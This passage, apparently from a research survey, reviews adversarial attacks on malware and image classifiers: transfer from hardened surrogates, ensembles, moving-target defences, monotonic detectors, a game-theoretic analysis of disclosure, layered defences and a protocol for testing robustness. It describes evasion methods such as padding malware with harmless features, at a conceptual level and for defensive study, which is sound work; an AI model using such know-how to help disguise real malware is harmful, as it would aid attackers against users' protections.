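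*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) also found that hardened surrogates worked better than ordinary ones against hardened targets. On CIFAR-10, attacks developed on ordinary surrogates raised the error rate of hardened targets by 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 9 points for hardened surrogates. The paper also reports little correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. This seems to contradict the first finding, but the correlation was measured among ten hardened surrogates, some hardened more effectively than others.

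The lack of correlation is also weak evidence, because a test with only ten surrogates could miss a moderate relationship. The coefficients ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and with so few surrogates even a coefficient of 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

The two studies do disagree about ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues found that hardened surrogates were slightly better against these too, while Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse. Their designs differ in several ways that could matter:

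| | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates compared | Ordinary and hardened versions of four networks | Ordinary and hardened models, then ten hardened models of varying robustness |
| Attack methods | One | Nine |
| Largest change to a pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 16 | 8 on CIFAR-10, 4 on ImageNet |
| Source of the hardened models | Trained by the researchers to resist changes of up to 2 | Published by many research groups |

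The size of the changes may explain much of the disagreement. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes of up to 16 can spoil a picture so badly that many models misclassify it, even if the models share no particular weakness. With that limit, a simple attack developed on a hardened model fooled ordinary models 78.5% of the time. With a limit of 4, the same attack developed on another hardened model fooled an ordinary model of the same design only 5.6% of the time.

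Even with the stricter limit, Wang and colleagues found that some defences of the same kind fail together. They tested eight purifiers, which try to remove an attacker's changes from a picture before a classifier sees it. An attack made without accounting for the purifiers got past them about 16% of the time on average. One developed on a ninth purifier succeeded about 80% of the time, although the eight worked in quite different ways. But the attacker had a large advantage, having developed the attack on the same classifier that the purifiers protected. Adversarial training held up much better, with attacks transferring among hardened classifiers only 5.8% of the time on average.

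### Ensembles and changing models

An ensemble of detectors resists an attack better than a single model only if a disguise that fools one member fails against others. Ordinary detectors can share too many weaknesses to meet this condition, as the nine that Alatawi combined did. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) proposes training each member on a random selection of features and hardening it separately.

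Ensembles can also raise more false alarms. If three detectors each flag 0.1% of harmless files, and one alarm is enough to block a file, together they may block as many as 0.3%. Requiring two alarms reduces false alarms, but the attacker then has to fool only two of the three detectors.

A defender can instead make the detector unpredictable. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) describes StratDef, a "moving-target" defence for malware detection that uses several models strategically to keep the attacker uncertain. A defender can also add randomness to a single model, but this may hide information the detector needs. Lucas and colleagues tried hiding a random 25% of a program's executable bytes before classifying it. This cut the success rate of their code-moving attack from 86% to 65%, but it also cut the detection rate for unmodified malware from 96% to 56% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

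Switching between specialised models can also work less well than training one model against several kinds of attack. Sitawarin and colleagues trained four image classifiers, each to resist attacks from a different public model. They calculated that a defender who switched between the four at random, in the best possible proportions, would get 73.0% accuracy against an attacker who chose surrogates equally well. A single classifier trained against all four public models was at least 90.4% accurate against each of them.

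Wang and colleagues likewise warn that randomly switching between models may fail when they share weaknesses, since one disguise could get past all of them. The secret key in Gmail's file-type classifier avoids this problem by changing how the network responds to the same bytes.

### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Malware authors often add harmless-looking material to a file because removing anything could break it. A monotonic detector makes such additions useless, because adding features can raise the file's score but never lower it.

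Suppose a detector flags any app with a total score of at least 2. One feature of a malicious app scores 3, and harmless features score −0.5 each. If the attacker adds five harmless features, the total falls to 0.5 and the app passes. A detector that used only the highest-scoring feature would still give the app a score of 3, however many harmless features the attacker added. Even a perfect surrogate would not help the attacker, because no addition would get the app past this detector.

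Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set out when this guarantee holds. Let P → P′ mean that the changes available to the attacker can turn program P into P′. Let φ(P) be the program's features, f the score and τ the threshold. A detector is robust if, whenever P → P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

If the attacker's changes can only raise the feature values, and higher values can only raise the score, the attacker cannot turn a program that the detector flags into one that it passes. Gimenez and colleagues also proved the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one by processing its features suitably.

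The main difficulty is finding features that an attacker can only raise. Adding imported functions to a program raises its import count, but adding bytes to a file lowers the share taken up by other byte values, which rules out many of EMBER's features. Gimenez and colleagues picked 40 features by hand, whereas EMBER has thousands.

They also propose learning suitable combinations from examples of attacks. For instance, an attacker who can replace one function call with an equivalent one can lower the count of either call, but not their total. When the combinations are learned this way, the guarantee covers only the kinds of change represented in the examples.

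A monotonic detector also loses useful evidence because it cannot count harmless features in a file's favour. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), this reduced the detection rate of an early monotonic malware classifier by 13%. The paper proposes a narrower guarantee for malicious PDFs, covering insertions into all but one part of the document's structure. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proposes another compromise, which ensures that malware detected with high confidence cannot evade detection through changes to the features that are easiest to alter.

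*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, November 2026) reports a monotonic Android detector, MalSets, that seems to largely avoid this drawback. MalSets uses a language model to turn each feature's name into a list of numbers, then keeps the largest value in each position. A final monotonic step converts the results into a score. Because MalSets works from feature names, it can use features that did not exist when it was trained. This is a considerable advantage, as 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year.

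Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 30 months of apps against five families of attack, some of which had full access to the detector. None of the attacks evaded it. Under attack, it had the highest F1 score of the detectors tested, and its performance on unmodified apps matched the state of the art. But its guarantee covers only additions to malware it already detects, and the tests did not include attackers who removed or concealed incriminating features.

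### Whether to publish a detector

Publishing a detector gives attackers a surrogate, and if the published model is the one in use, as it was at Gmail, the surrogate is an exact copy of the target. Publication also lets outsiders look for faults and report them to the vendor. The argument for secrecy is weaker when the detector runs on customers' machines, because a skilled attacker can extract it, as Liang and colleagues did with Chrome's phishing filter. Secrecy may then hinder honest researchers more than determined attackers.

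A vendor could describe its methods and test results but keep the parameters private, or it could release a separate model for study. PubDef suggests that the vendor could then train the private model to resist attacks developed on the public one.

Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to study a much smaller disclosure, namely whether a model has been hardened. The attacker chooses an ordinary or a hardened surrogate, and the defender chooses an ordinary or a hardened target. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. This table gives the target's error rate for one attack on ImageNet:

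| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker does better by matching the defender's choice. If the defender announces the choice in advance, the defender's best option is the hardened target. The attacker then responds with a hardened surrogate, which gives an error rate of 36.41%.

If the choice is secret, the defender can pick at random. Let q be the probability of using the ordinary target. The attacker's two options are equally good when

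58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.215. Whichever surrogate the attacker uses, the expected error rate is then 36.07%. Announcing the choice therefore costs the defender 0.34 percentage points.

The researchers repeated this calculation for nine attacks on two image collections. Disclosure caused a loss of between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 cases and no loss in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

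These small losses depend on the assumption that an open defender must commit to a single model. A defender could instead announce that it uses the ordinary model 21.5% of the time, without revealing when. The attacker would gain nothing from knowing the probabilities, since both surrogates would still do equally well. In this game, then, the loss comes from giving up random choice rather than from openness itself. The game leaves out the faults that outsiders might find, and little can be concluded from it about publishing a model's parameters, which reveals far more.

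### When layers fail together

A file that gets past static scanning may still face behaviour monitoring when it runs and cloud analysis on the vendor's servers. A reputation system may also check how long the file has been in circulation, how many computers have it and who signed it. Lucas and colleagues point out that an attacker has to evade all the components, of which static analysis is often only the first.

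Suppose static scanning misses 40% of a set of disguised files and behaviour monitoring misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 4% of the files get past both. But if the scanner also misses every file that monitoring misses, 10% get past both, the same as with monitoring alone.

Layers are more likely to miss the same files if they use similar features or training data. One layer may also control what the others examine, as Gmail's file-type classifier and Chrome's phishing filter did, so an attacker who fools it may avoid the others too. Losing the internet connection removes both cloud analysis and up-to-date reputation data, which may help explain why some antivirus products detected much less malware offline. An attacker can also remove a layer by disabling the monitoring software, without disguising anything.

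A vendor, unlike most outsiders, can measure the overlap by recording each layer's verdict on the same disguised files.

### How to test a defence

A defender who wants to know whether a detector resists surrogate attacks could test it as follows:

1. Set the threshold using recent harmless files from the place where the detector will run, and reset it after adding the defence. Report the false positive rate and the share of ordinary malware detected. *EXE-Bench* (2026), which ranks Windows malware detectors, compares them at a false positive rate of 1%, while Lucas and colleagues used 0.1%. Their test set contained 13,926 harmless programs, so their threshold depended on only about 14 false alarms.

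2. Use malware that is newer than the detector's training data, and keep variants of the same program out of both the training and test sets. Retest after the detector has been in use for some months.

3. Develop attacks on several surrogates, including public models, models trained on the target's verdicts, hardened models and an ensemble. Report the most successful attack as well as the average. Fenaux and colleagues found that the best attack on hardened CIFAR-10 targets added 17.19 percentage points to the error rate with a hardened surrogate, but only 4.61 with an ordinary one.

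4. Build real files, emails or traffic and check that they still do what the attacker needs. Count an evasion only if they do.

5. Compare each attack with random changes of the same kind and size, allowing the same number of queries. Include an attacker who has those queries but no surrogate.

6. Let the attacker know how the defence works, and try changes that were missing from its training. Include attacks with full access to the detector, but do not rely on them alone. Awad and colleagues note that some earlier defences only hid a model's gradients and gave a false sense of security. A surrogate could still supply useful gradients against such a defence.

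7. Compare defences on the same malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) uses only malware that every version of a detector catches before modification. This makes the comparison fair but favours easily detected malware, so the results for each detector's full set of detections are worth reporting too.

8. Report how many files the test used. If none of 100 disguised files gets through, the true evasion rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.
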